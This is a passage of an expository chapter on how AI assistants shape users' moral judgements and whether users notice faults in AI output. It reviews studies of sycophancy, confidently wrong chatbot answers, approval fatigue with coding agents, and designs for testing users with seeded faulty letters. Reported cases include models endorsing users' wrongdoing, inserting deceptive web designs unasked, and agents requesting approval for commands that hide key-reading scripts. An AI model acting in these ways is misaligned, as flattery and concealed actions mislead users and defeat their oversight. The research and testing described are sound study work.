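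These averages cover topics with very different rates. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, where such ratings were rare. Sharma and colleagues found that about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three scales, while the chart in Anthropic's summary shows closer to 9.5%. The same chart shows about 1.2% for business and finance. That may mean people keep using their own judgement at work, but the rule about business letters would also lower the figure.

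Users usually took an active part. Nearly all of those in the value judgement group asked for a verdict outright, with questions like "am I wrong?", and they rarely argued with the answer. Most often, the assistant judged someone's character, such as calling a partner toxic, usually after hearing one side of the story. In the action group, the assistant most often wrote a complete script, ready to send, and the most common subject was personal relationships, followed by careers. Moderate and severe ratings were also more common among users who were in distress, were attached to or dependent on the assistant, or treated it as an authority.

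### What the users did next

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that people had gone on to act against their values, such as regret over a message they had sent. They found such signs in 0.018% of conversations, or about one for every fifty conversations rated moderate or severe for action, but found none for value judgements.

Some of the other 98% of scripts may have done harm that users didn't report. A user who is pleased with a script has no reason to come back and say so, and one who regrets sending it may tell a friend instead. The researchers looked at each conversation on its own, so they would also miss a user who returned the next day in a new conversation. They say their figures are probably a lower bound. The zero for value judgements is even less informative, because someone whose moral views have shifted may not know it.

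The researchers applied the same scales to more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Approval was high for conversations with moderate or severe potential, but fell well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values. It stayed high when users had taken on false beliefs and seemed to be acting on them.

The fall in ratings is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used regret as one of the signs for picking out these conversations, so low ratings are partly to be expected. They also report a fall for distorted value judgements, but while developing the test for such cases they found no clear example to check it against.

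Moderate and severe ratings became more common in this feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the topics where they were already common. The researchers could not identify the cause. Users may have come to trust Claude with more personal matters, or different users may have started leaving feedback.

Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which scores possible replies. In a separate experiment, the researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to choose among them. Replies that took over the user's judgement became neither much more nor much less common after this selection, so the preference model did little to discourage them.

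The reliability of the rates depends on the model that assigned them. When one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, the model's rating matched exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. But one level is the difference between mild and moderate, which determines whether a conversation enters the main results. In a test on user feedback, the first model also discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. All the data come from Claude, whose users and manner may differ from those of other assistants. The study is a better guide to the kinds of thing that happen, and to the topics where they are common, than to exactly how often they happen.

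### Who asks chatbots moral questions

The study rates value judgement as "none" when Claude helps someone think through a painful dilemma, but "mild" when a user keeps asking whether to buy a Honda or a Toyota. The ratings therefore don't measure how often people bring moral questions to Claude.

Researchers can survey people directly about using AI for moral advice. In a preprint, *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) asked 695 American adults how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, on a seven-point scale from never to once a day or more. They ran one survey in March 2025 and another in September. People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, even though religious leaders have warned against relying on AI for guidance. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, so religious practice accounted for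 about a tenth of the variation between people. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics.

The main explanation seems to be that religious participants seek moral advice more often in general, including from thirteen other sources, none of them religious. When Zheng and colleagues controlled for this habit, open-mindedness about moral issues and how far people saw chatbots as moral authorities, the link almost disappeared in the first survey. A small link remained in the second, which also controlled for deference to authority and a tendency to see chatbots as human-like. Seeing chatbots as moral authorities separately explained a smaller part of the link in both surveys.

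This suggests that believers consult chatbots in addition to other people, not instead of them. Someone who asks a friend, a colleague and a chatbot is more likely to hear a disagreement than someone who asks only the chatbot. But everyone answered all the questions in a single sitting, so the surveys can't establish what causes what. Some people may also choose higher numbers whenever a question asks how often they do something, which would make the habit look more important than it is. The researchers didn't ask whether anyone followed the advice.

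Insights' *New Research From Barna Finds Young Christians Turning to Chatbots* reports a survey by the research firm Barna Group and the technology company Gloo in which 40% of Gen Z and Millennial respondents considered advice from AI as trustworthy as a pastor's. A person can hold that opinion without ever having asked a chatbot about right and wrong, so the figure doesn't measure use.

None of these figures is a rate of moral questions per user or per conversation, so an investigator who wants one for a workplace will have to collect it. Asking "How often do you seek moral advice from the assistant?" would find the day Farrow asked about the old debt, if he thinks of that as moral advice. It would miss the refusals, because he asked only for a polite letter. The investigator can draw better questions from the map, such as "Have you asked the assistant this week to write to someone you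 were turning down?" and "How did you know that the reason given in the letter was true?"

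## Testing whether users notice a moral problem

The map of the letting agency predicts that Farrow will approve refusals that give a false reason. An investigator can test this with seeded cases, without relying on his own account. The investigator adds letters with a known problem to a batch of ordinary ones and records which letters Farrow corrects, queries or approves.

The agent must have access to the evidence against a faulty letter, for instance in a file he can open. The batch also needs plenty of sound letters. If every letter were faulty, an agent who objected to all of them would get a perfect score, even though he would be useless as a checker.

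### Hits, false alarms and reluctance to object

The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty letters that Farrow objects to, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound letters he objects to. Signal detection theory turns these rates into separate measures of how well he tells faulty letters from sound ones and how readily he objects.

The theory assumes that every letter arouses some amount of suspicion. Among sound letters the amounts form a bell curve, and among faulty letters they form another of the same width but with a higher average. Farrow objects when his suspicion passes a threshold. Two formulas follow:

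d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the averages of the two curves. It is 0 for someone who objects to sound and faulty letters equally often. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. The higher c is, the more suspicion Farrow needs before he objects.

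Suppose he checks 100 letters drafted by a trainee, ten of them faulty, and then a matched set drafted by the AI assistant. The table gives invented results for the trainee's letters and two possible results for the assistant's.

| Letters | H | F | Faulty letters caught (of 10) | Needless objections (of 90) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee's | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 9 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
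| Assistant's, result A | 0.50 | 0.02 | 5 | 2 | 2.05 | 1.03 |
| Assistant's, result B | 0.50 | 0.33 | 5 | 30 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

For the trainee's letters, d' is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12, and c is −(0.84 − 1.28)/2 = 0.22. In both results for the assistant's letters, Farrow misses half the false reasons, so the hit rate alone would not distinguish them. In result A, he can still tell good letters from bad almost as well as before, but he has become reluctant to object. In result B, he objects as readily as before but can barely tell which letters deserve it. A clearer view of the applicant's file might help with B. For A, the agency would do better to make objecting easier or remind staff that the assistant makes mistakes.

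Farrow may stay silent because he notices a false reason and lets it pass, which is a failure to act, or because he hasn't read the letter. A high criterion doesn't distinguish between the two. If he read only five in eight of the assistant's letters, as carefully as he read the trainee's, H would fall to 0.50 and F to about 0.06, giving a d' of 1.53 and a c of 0.77. Skipping letters therefore looks partly like poor discrimination and partly like reluctance. Reading times and a few questions afterwards can help separate these explanations.

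Ten faulty letters are also too few to say much about one person, since two lucky guesses would move H by 0.20. A study of an agency would usually need to combine results from several agents. If an agent caught all ten, H would be 1 and z would be infinite. Researchers commonly avoid this by adding 0.5 to the number of objections and 1 to the number of letters before calculating each rate.

### Programmers who checked and still missed

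Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, deliberately put faults into the work of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software with little supervision. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without careful checking. Some knew at the time that they weren't checking carefully, and one called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others realised only when something went visibly wrong, such as when one found that an AI system had cited an article that didn't exist.

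In the experiment that followed, 36 programmers each completed six short tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, code that visibly failed an automatic check for another, and code with a silent defect for the third, meaning that it passed the check but broke one of the task's requirements. Although the instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions, the programmers resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 79% of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

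Hardly any of the programmers had accepted the code without checking it. In one task, the agent had to calculate what a member owed, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The researchers went through each programmer's messages, tests and edits to find where they had stopped checking.

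| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automatic check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People who had not followed this path fixed two further defects. The largest drop came between the first two stages, where people were checking things that could not have exposed the problem. In five cases, the programmer had the evidence that revealed the problem but didn't understand it. Farrow could fail in the same ways. He might reread the letter only for spelling, open the file only to confirm the address, or look at twelve payslips without realising that they contradict the letter. An investigator who counted opened files would wrongly give him credit in the last two cases.

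Other signs of care were only partly useful. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements were not reliable signs. Programmers' ratings of their own thoroughness helped, but only when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks.

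A visible failure may make people more alert for a short time. Programmers resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Overall, programmers resolved silent defects no more often after a visible failure than before one.

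The resolution rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. One participant said that failing a task had made him suspect a trap. Real reviewers seldom get such a warning, so the second-round figure may overstate how well they would do in ordinary work. The main results also give only the hit rate, not the false-alarm rate (how often participants needlessly changed correct code), so readers can't tell whether the programmers had trouble telling good code from bad or were slow to object.

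### Following a wrong answer

That calculation can be done for an experiment on puzzles. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny, as distinct from offloading, where a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the result. Their questions came from a test in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

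In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone on seven questions and another 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others. Those with access consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit and rejecting a right one as a false alarm, the hit rate H is 0.202 and the false-alarm rate F is 0.073. That gives a d' of about 0.62 and a c of about 1.14. These people could barely tell the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones, and they were reluctant to reject either. The calculation is rough because it pools different people and covers only the questions they chose to ask for help with.

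"Surrender" may overstate what happened. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the questions right, and the chatbot's mistakes were ones people tend to make without it, so some of those who followed a wrong answer would have given it anyway. The effect on accuracy is better evidence of the chatbot's influence. People with access to it, including those who never opened it, got 31.5% right when it was set to give wrong answers and 71.0% when it was set to give right ones. A study of refusal letters also needs a comparison with agents who write their own letters, because they sometimes invent reasons too.

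Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit on each question made people less accurate, but there was no reliable sign that the limit changed how selectively they followed the chatbot.

In the third experiment, some participants could earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they were right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and 7.8% of its right answers, compared with 12.4%. By the same rough calculation, d' was about 0.3 in the control group and 1.2 in this group, while c was only slightly lower, at 0.8 instead of 1.0. The incentives and feedback mainly made participants better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

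The same people received both the money and the feedback, so it isn't clear which one helped. Feedback would be much harder to provide for moral mistakes at work, since applicants seldom complain about a plausible letter.

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

People often check something because they are unsure of it. If Farrow thinks "I'm not sure that's why we turned her down", he has a reason to open the file. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether offering people an AI answer removes this kind of hesitation.

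In five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose details that an AI model almost always got wrong, and let some participants see its answers. In the first experiment, people without access to the AI's answers declined 36% of the time, and those with access declined 6% of the time. In a repeat with prepared AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

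The later experiments also offered some people 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining to answer cost nothing. The third and fourth experiments reminded them of this at every question, and in the fourth the AI's answer appeared unprompted.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
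|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third: advice on request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Third: advice on request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fourth: advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fourth: advice shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment raised willingness to decline by about six percentage points among people who had AI advice, but they remained far less willing than people without it. In the second experiment, which stated the payment rule only at the start, payment made no reliable difference to declining. Payment made people ask for advice less often in the experiments where they had a choice. It also raised the accuracy of people with access to AI in all three experiments that used it, but they were still right less often than people who had no AI.

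The second experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without payment, average confidence was 29.6 for people on their own and 75.9 for those with access to the AI. So an investigator who asked Farrow how sure he was about a letter might learn more about whether he had used the assistant than about whether he was right.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on this AI can't have been sensible delegation, because its answers were usually wrong. But the participants had no way of knowing that, and they didn't know which model they were using. People who have found chatbots right about most things had some reason to trust this one. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows whether advice that was usually correct would reduce "I don't know" answers as much. Since nearly all the advice was wrong, the experiments also can't show how well people distinguish good advice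 from bad.

Still, the option to decline is worth copying. If Farrow can only approve or correct a letter, a doubtful approval looks the same as a careless one. A third button marked "not sure" would let him record his doubt.

### Approving requests by habit

AI agents that act on a user's computer often ask permission before they change a file, run a command or fetch data. Each request gives the user a chance to notice a problem, but a morning's work can produce dozens. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying attention to what they approve. The paper bases its argument on earlier research and reports no new measurements.

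Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed another 115. Participants said that how closely they examined a request depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the time they had and what might go wrong. They were warier of requests that involved sensitive data, destructive actions or work outside the task. The researchers warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of what users want, because it may reflect fatigue. Participants were describing their own habits, so they may have reported more care than an observer would see.

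Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. It compared approving each action, having an AI model review the actions, and writing rules in advance about which consequences to allow. Human supervisors had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do. Rules written in advance blocked fewer of these actions than either of the other methods.

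In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, 158 of them with confirmed harm. They say users often approve every request without checking or turn the requests off. Because the sample includes only incidents people chose to publish, it can't show how common these problems are. Some failures also have little to do with the user's attention. An agent may ask a user to approve an ordinary build command when nothing on the screen shows that a hidden script will read his private keys.

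For the same reason, a high approval rate proves little by itself. Someone who approves 97 requests out of 100 may be ignoring them, or may have an assistant that makes reasonable requests. Testers can use seeded requests to tell these users apart. In the letting agency, the assistant might ask to open an applicant's payslips, which it needs for the task, and later ask to search her social media accounts, which it doesn't. A letting agent who allows both has missed the difference or doesn't care about it, while one who refuses both has a high hit rate and an equally high false-alarm rate. The position of the unnecessary request matters too, since users may look more closely at the third request of the day than at the fortieth.

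### From wrong answers to wrongs

All these experiments concern errors of fact or technique, or requests that exceed a task. None measured whether people notice when an AI system's work is dishonest, unfair or cruel. Shaw and Nave list moral judgement among the kinds of reasoning that future studies should test. Their results make it likely that people will miss moral problems in AI output, since someone who never checks a reason can't discover that it is a lie. The results don't show how often this happens, or whether people are better or worse at catching moral faults than other mistakes.

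There are reasons to expect a difference in either direction. A cruel sentence may make a user uncomfortable in a way that a faulty formula doesn't. But a programmer who finds that the code ignores refunds knows it is wrong, whereas Farrow can learn that nobody compared rental histories and still miss the moral problem because he regards the sentence as routine politeness. A test needs to distinguish failing to find the fact from failing to see the moral problem in it.

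One way is to put two kinds of fault in the same batch of letters. Some letters give the wrong date for the return of a deposit, and others give a false reason for the refusal. If Farrow catches the wrong dates but not the false reasons, he is checking the letters, and something about the moral fault makes him miss it. The comparison is fair only if both faults are equally easy to find. The investigator can check this beforehand by telling a separate group exactly what to look for and timing how long they take to find each kind.

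The sound letters should include some that resemble the faulty ones. The sentence "the landlord preferred an applicant with a stronger rental history" can appear in two letters, one about a landlord who compared histories and one about a landlord who didn't. Someone who objects to both letters has learned to distrust the phrase, while someone who objects only to the second has connected it with what happened to the applicant.

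Asking Farrow to look for ethical problems would also spoil the test, because it would no longer show whether he notices them unprompted. It is better to ask him to get the letters ready to send, and to let him change or query anything. Afterwards, the investigator can ask an open question, such as whether any letter bothered him, and only then point to the sentence and ask what he made of it. If Farrow says he saw that it was false and left it, he failed at judging or acting. His answer to the last question is the least reliable, because people who are shown a problem may believe they had already seen it.

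Programmers can prove that code is faulty by running it, but a test of moral faults needs a different kind of answer key. The standard of agreed norms provides one by including only cases on which people who do the job agree. This excludes the hardest moral questions, but they aren't needed to test whether users notice a problem.

Deceptive designs in software offer realistic material for such a test. These designs, also called dark patterns, trick or pressure customers, for example with a countdown for an offer that never ends. *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2025) reported that ChatGPT put such designs into websites unasked and without warning. *Deception at Scale* (2025) examined about a thousand AI-generated parts of online shops and found that some models produced many more deceptive designs than others. An investigator could give developers one checkout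 page with a false countdown and another with a layout error, then see which they fix. This would test whether developers catch the deception, which can't be learned by counting deceptive designs in AI output.

Faults should be rare enough that the test resembles ordinary work. If a third of the letters contain lies, Farrow will soon start looking for them, as the programmer who suspected a trap did. But when faults are rare, the investigator needs many more letters to measure the hit rate reliably, so a more realistic test takes longer. Seeded letters must never reach real applicants, and the agency should explain the test to its staff afterwards.

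### Making people think first

If an AI answer discourages doubt, people might do better by forming a view before they see it. Mitchell and colleagues point to anchoring, the tendency to agree more readily with a decision when people see it before making their own. "Cognitive forcing" designs interrupt this, for instance by requiring users to answer first or making them wait. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported that such designs can reduce over-reliance on AI in AI-assisted decisions. That supports trying them on moral questions, but doesn't show that they help people notice a problem nobody has pointed out.

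Making people request an AI's answer is probably not enough to get them to form their own. Marcoccia and colleagues found that "I don't know" responses fell by almost the same amount whether people had to request the answer or it appeared automatically.

The content of the prompt therefore matters. Before Farrow sees a draft refusal, the agency could ask him to type his reason for turning the applicant down, so that he has something specific to compare with the letter. If he can't think of a reason, he finds out that he is about to refuse someone he hasn't considered. A general question such as "Have you thought about ethics?" gives him nothing to compare, and he can click through it as easily as a permission request.

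A prompt of this kind might work simply because it makes Farrow slow down. To find out, the investigator could compare agents who type the reason first with agents who wait for the same length of time and agents who see the draft at once. If typing the reason raises H while the false-alarm rate, F, stays low, agents have become better at spotting false reasons. If H and F rise together and d' doesn't, agents have only become more suspicious, and they will spend extra time on letters that were fine. The test should also run for several weeks, because an agent who types "not suitable" forty times a day is likely to start doing it out of habit.

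## Testing how AI advice changes moral verdicts

When Farrow asks the assistant whether an applicant's old debt should still count against her, he has already noticed the moral question, but the answer may impair his judgement of it. He may even abandon a sound view because the answer is stated so confidently.

In the basic experiment, people judge a case, receive advice on it, and judge it again. The first verdict shows where each person started, but asking for it can change the result, because people who have written down a verdict may be less willing to change it. Farrow would normally ask the assistant before he had settled on a view. An investigator can check whether the first question affects the result by skipping it for half the participants and comparing the two groups' final verdicts.

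The experiment also needs two comparison groups. One judges the case twice without advice, since people change their answers for other reasons, such as having more time to think. The other gets the same advice, word for word, from a colleague. If people follow the colleague just as readily, replacing the assistant with a human adviser would achieve little.

### How far a verdict moves

A common measure of influence is the weight of advice:

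weight of advice = (final verdict − initial verdict) / (advice − initial verdict)

Suppose agents rate how much the debt should count against the applicant, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (enough to refuse her). Farrow says 70, the assistant recommends 30, and Farrow changes his rating to 50. The weight is (50 − 70) / (30 − 70) = 0.5, so he moved halfway to the assistant's rating. The weight would be 0 if he had kept his first rating, 1 if he had adopted the assistant's, and negative if he had moved away from it.

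The measure becomes unreliable when the advice is close to the first verdict. If Farrow had started at 32 and ended at 27, he would have moved only five points, but the weight would be 2.5. If he had started at 30, the formula would divide by zero.

A weight of 0.5 doesn't show a failure. Farrow may have changed his rating because the assistant pointed out a fact he had overlooked, that the applicant had repaid the debt six years ago. A colleague with the same two ratings may have changed theirs because the answer sounded confident. A third agent, whose weight is 0, may have considered the advice and rejected it, or never read it.

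Cases with an agreed answer help test this, as long as the investigator mixes good advice with bad, like the sound and faulty letters in the seeded batch. Someone whose verdicts move as far towards the bad advice as towards the good isn't telling them apart.

### Bare verdicts and verdicts with reasons

In an early experiment on moral advice from ChatGPT, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) used the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several others. ChatGPT's advice on the problem was inconsistent. According to *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), people tended to follow the advice but underestimated its influence, believing that they had decided for themselves. An investigator therefore still needs a group that gets no advice, and can't just ask Farrow whether the assistant swayed him. Asking him what he would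 have said without the advice is still useful, because the gap between his guess and that group's verdicts shows how much influence goes unnoticed.

Venerina and colleagues then tested whether giving reasons for advice makes a difference. They randomly divided 165 people into four groups and gave them 18 trolley-type dilemmas. The first group answered without any influence. Members of the second joined a video call with six actors, who all gave the same answer, either before or after the participant did. The third group heard a synthetic voice give its answer, and the fourth heard the voice add a sentence or two of justification, such as that one option would save more lives. Participants believed the voice came from an AI system, but a researcher was playing recordings. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors and the voice gave answers that most people would find unacceptable.

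The researchers scored conformity on an index where lower numbers mean more conformity. Compared with people who heard bare answers, those who heard reasons scored 0.31 lower and those who faced the six actors scored 0.42 lower. The 0.11 difference between reasons and actors could easily be due to chance. But with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, so it doesn't establish that a machine that gives reasons is as influential as a crowd.

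The crowd may have influenced people differently from the AI. Participants spoke their answers aloud and wrote them on a private form. In the group with actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard reasons and 0.8% in the group that heard bare answers. Venerina and colleagues conclude that people went along with the crowd in public, while the AI's reasons changed what they thought. The figures fit that conclusion, but nobody asked the participants again later, so the change may not have outlasted the session.

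In interviews, people who had heard only bare answers tended to dismiss the AI as undertrained or soulless. Those who had heard reasons often credited it with knowing more about ethics. One of them said the AI had made the right position clearer but the decision was entirely their own. That person may have understood an argument, or may have deferred to the AI without realising it. The experiment can't show whether people weighed the justifications or were impressed that a machine offered any, because no group heard an irrelevant or foolish reason.

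A related result suggests that people pay less attention to an adviser's reasons when they like its conclusion. Participants in a study by Park and colleagues most often preferred an adviser that shared their values but reached the opposite decision. The study also offered two advisers that recommended the decision those values favoured, one arguing from the participant's own values and the other from competing ones. Participants chose the first 31% of the time and the second 29%, so the difference in reasoning had little effect on their choice.

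Those reasons matter in the next case. An adviser that recommends refusing a promotion because a bigger offer may come later will presumably recommend accepting the bigger offer, even if the parent who asked cares most about time with the children. When participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing the advisers' recommendations, their choices shifted by about 13 percentage points from the adviser that shared only their reasons towards the one that shared both their reasons and their decision. A before-and-after version of the study could show whether such advisers also change people's minds.

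### Two weeks later

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the influence lasts. In Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral each of eight acts was, from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot had hidden instructions to move the rating down if it was above 5 and up if it was below. For the other four, they discussed something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the acts again.

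| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Harmless chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The immediate change is fairly convincing, because matched ratings did not change after the harmless chats. But some of it may have come from spending five more minutes thinking about the act, which the people chatting about pets did not do. A neutral discussion of the same act would be a better control.

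The claim that the change lasted is much less certain. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway. Someone who gives an act an 8 in a severe mood will probably give it a lower number on another day. The table's row for harmless chats doesn't show this drift, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ratings cancel out.

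Teng and colleagues separated persuasion from drift in a supplementary analysis. When people rated an act and then discussed only harmless topics, ratings that started above 5 had fallen significantly by the follow-up, while those that started below 5 had risen somewhat. Ratings that the chatbot had talked down stayed roughly the same, so the gap between them and the matched ratings from the harmless conversations shrank. The researchers interpreted this as persuasion that persisted independently of the drift. A fair test would compare the whole change over two weeks with the change in matched ratings, but they analysed the first five minutes and the following two weeks separately. Investigators can avoid the problem by choosing the direction of the advice at random instead of basing it on the person's first rating.

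"Moral values" is also a broad term for ratings of eight acts. The conversations had only a weak and inconsistent effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved. The chatbot also had instructions to persuade, which an ordinary assistant usually doesn't have.

### Advice that takes the user's side

The weight of advice measures how far a person's judgement moves toward the advice, so it cannot be used when the assistant already agrees with the user. If Farrow writes that he is refusing the applicant because of her debt, and the assistant replies that he is right to protect the landlord, his verdict stays the same. But he may hold it more firmly and be less willing to hear her side. Studies of sycophancy therefore have to measure confidence and intentions as well as verdicts.

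Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the fullest of these studies, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, in *Science*. They first gave 11,587 questions, posts and statements about people's conduct to 11 models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Among responses that took a clear position, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

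The headline figure of 49% appears to mean percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models averaged 48 points higher, at about 87%. A relative increase of 49% would have brought the models to only about 58%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that individual models were 38 to 55 points above the human figure.

The other two sets of material described worse conduct. One contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict. The researchers chose only posts where the forum's voters had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The Decoder describes a poster who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while OpenAI's GPT-4o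 sided with the poster and pointed to their intention.

The last set contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as lying about when one had sent documents or copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. The models endorsed the act in 47% of the responses that took a clear position. The median model gave only 1,432 such responses, so the 47% is not a share of all 6,560 statements.

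Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants read about one of four conflicts and imagined themselves as the person Reddit voters had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The first experiment also varied the reply's tone (warm or machine-like), and the second varied its stated source (a person or an AI system). In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were, on a seven-point scale, among people whose conduct the AI endorsed.

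| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| First: imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Second: imagined conflict, stated source varied (801 people) | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Third: live chat about a real conflict (800 people) | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

People also rated the quality of the endorsing replies about 9 to 15% higher. In the first and third experiments, they trusted the endorsing AI 6 to 9% more and were about 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. A developer that trained an assistant on users' approval could therefore make it more sycophantic without meaning to.

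Neither the reply's tone nor its stated source reliably changed its effect on people's verdicts. Participants who believed an AI system had written the reply trusted it less and thought it was worse, but it influenced them just as much. Telling Farrow that advice comes from a machine is therefore unlikely to protect him. People who saw the adviser as objective were more strongly affected, and participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as fair or honest. The endorsing replies also mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which may partly explain their influence.

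The experiments had no group that received a neutral reply, so the gap could have arisen because endorsement made people surer, because criticism made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often read replies meant to be neutral as approval. They also warn that Reddit voters and American participants may not represent other people's norms, although the results on the Reddit posts held up with other human judges.

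The live chats are the most realistic test, and they produced the smallest effects. They also have no agreed answer about who was at fault. The chatbot got only one side of each conflict, and some of the people it criticised may have had nothing to apologise for. The ratings show a change in people's intentions, but nobody checked whether they later made up with the other person.

*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter in Science responding to the study, begins by accepting that the study establishes a causal link between how developers align their models and how people behave afterwards. The main uncertainty is how large the effect is in ordinary use. The study's 11 models included GPT-4o, which newer systems have overtaken, so the rates may not apply to the assistant a particular office uses.

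The agency can test its own assistant with little effort. The investigator writes up one deposit dispute twice, once as the landlord would describe it and once as the tenant would, with the same facts in both. If the assistant tells each that they are in the right, its advice depends on who is asking.

Other biases push advice in the same direction for everyone. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by doing nothing. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that language models amplify this bias in moral decisions. If the letting agency's assistant has it, it may advise Farrow to stay silent when he asks whether to tell a tenant about a colleague's mistake. Test cases should therefore include some where the agreed answer is to act and some where it is to hold back. The investigator should also ask about each case both ways ("Should I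 tell her?" and "Should I keep quiet?") to check whether the advice depends on the wording.

### When people resist advice, and when it helps

People do not automatically accept what an AI system recommends. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American military cadets who had spent three months working with an adviser in simulated operations. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for 21. The cadets then chose among five options in an imaginary war, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians (option 1) to sacrificing all the civilians to save the soldiers (option 5). Option 5 would cause the fewest total deaths.

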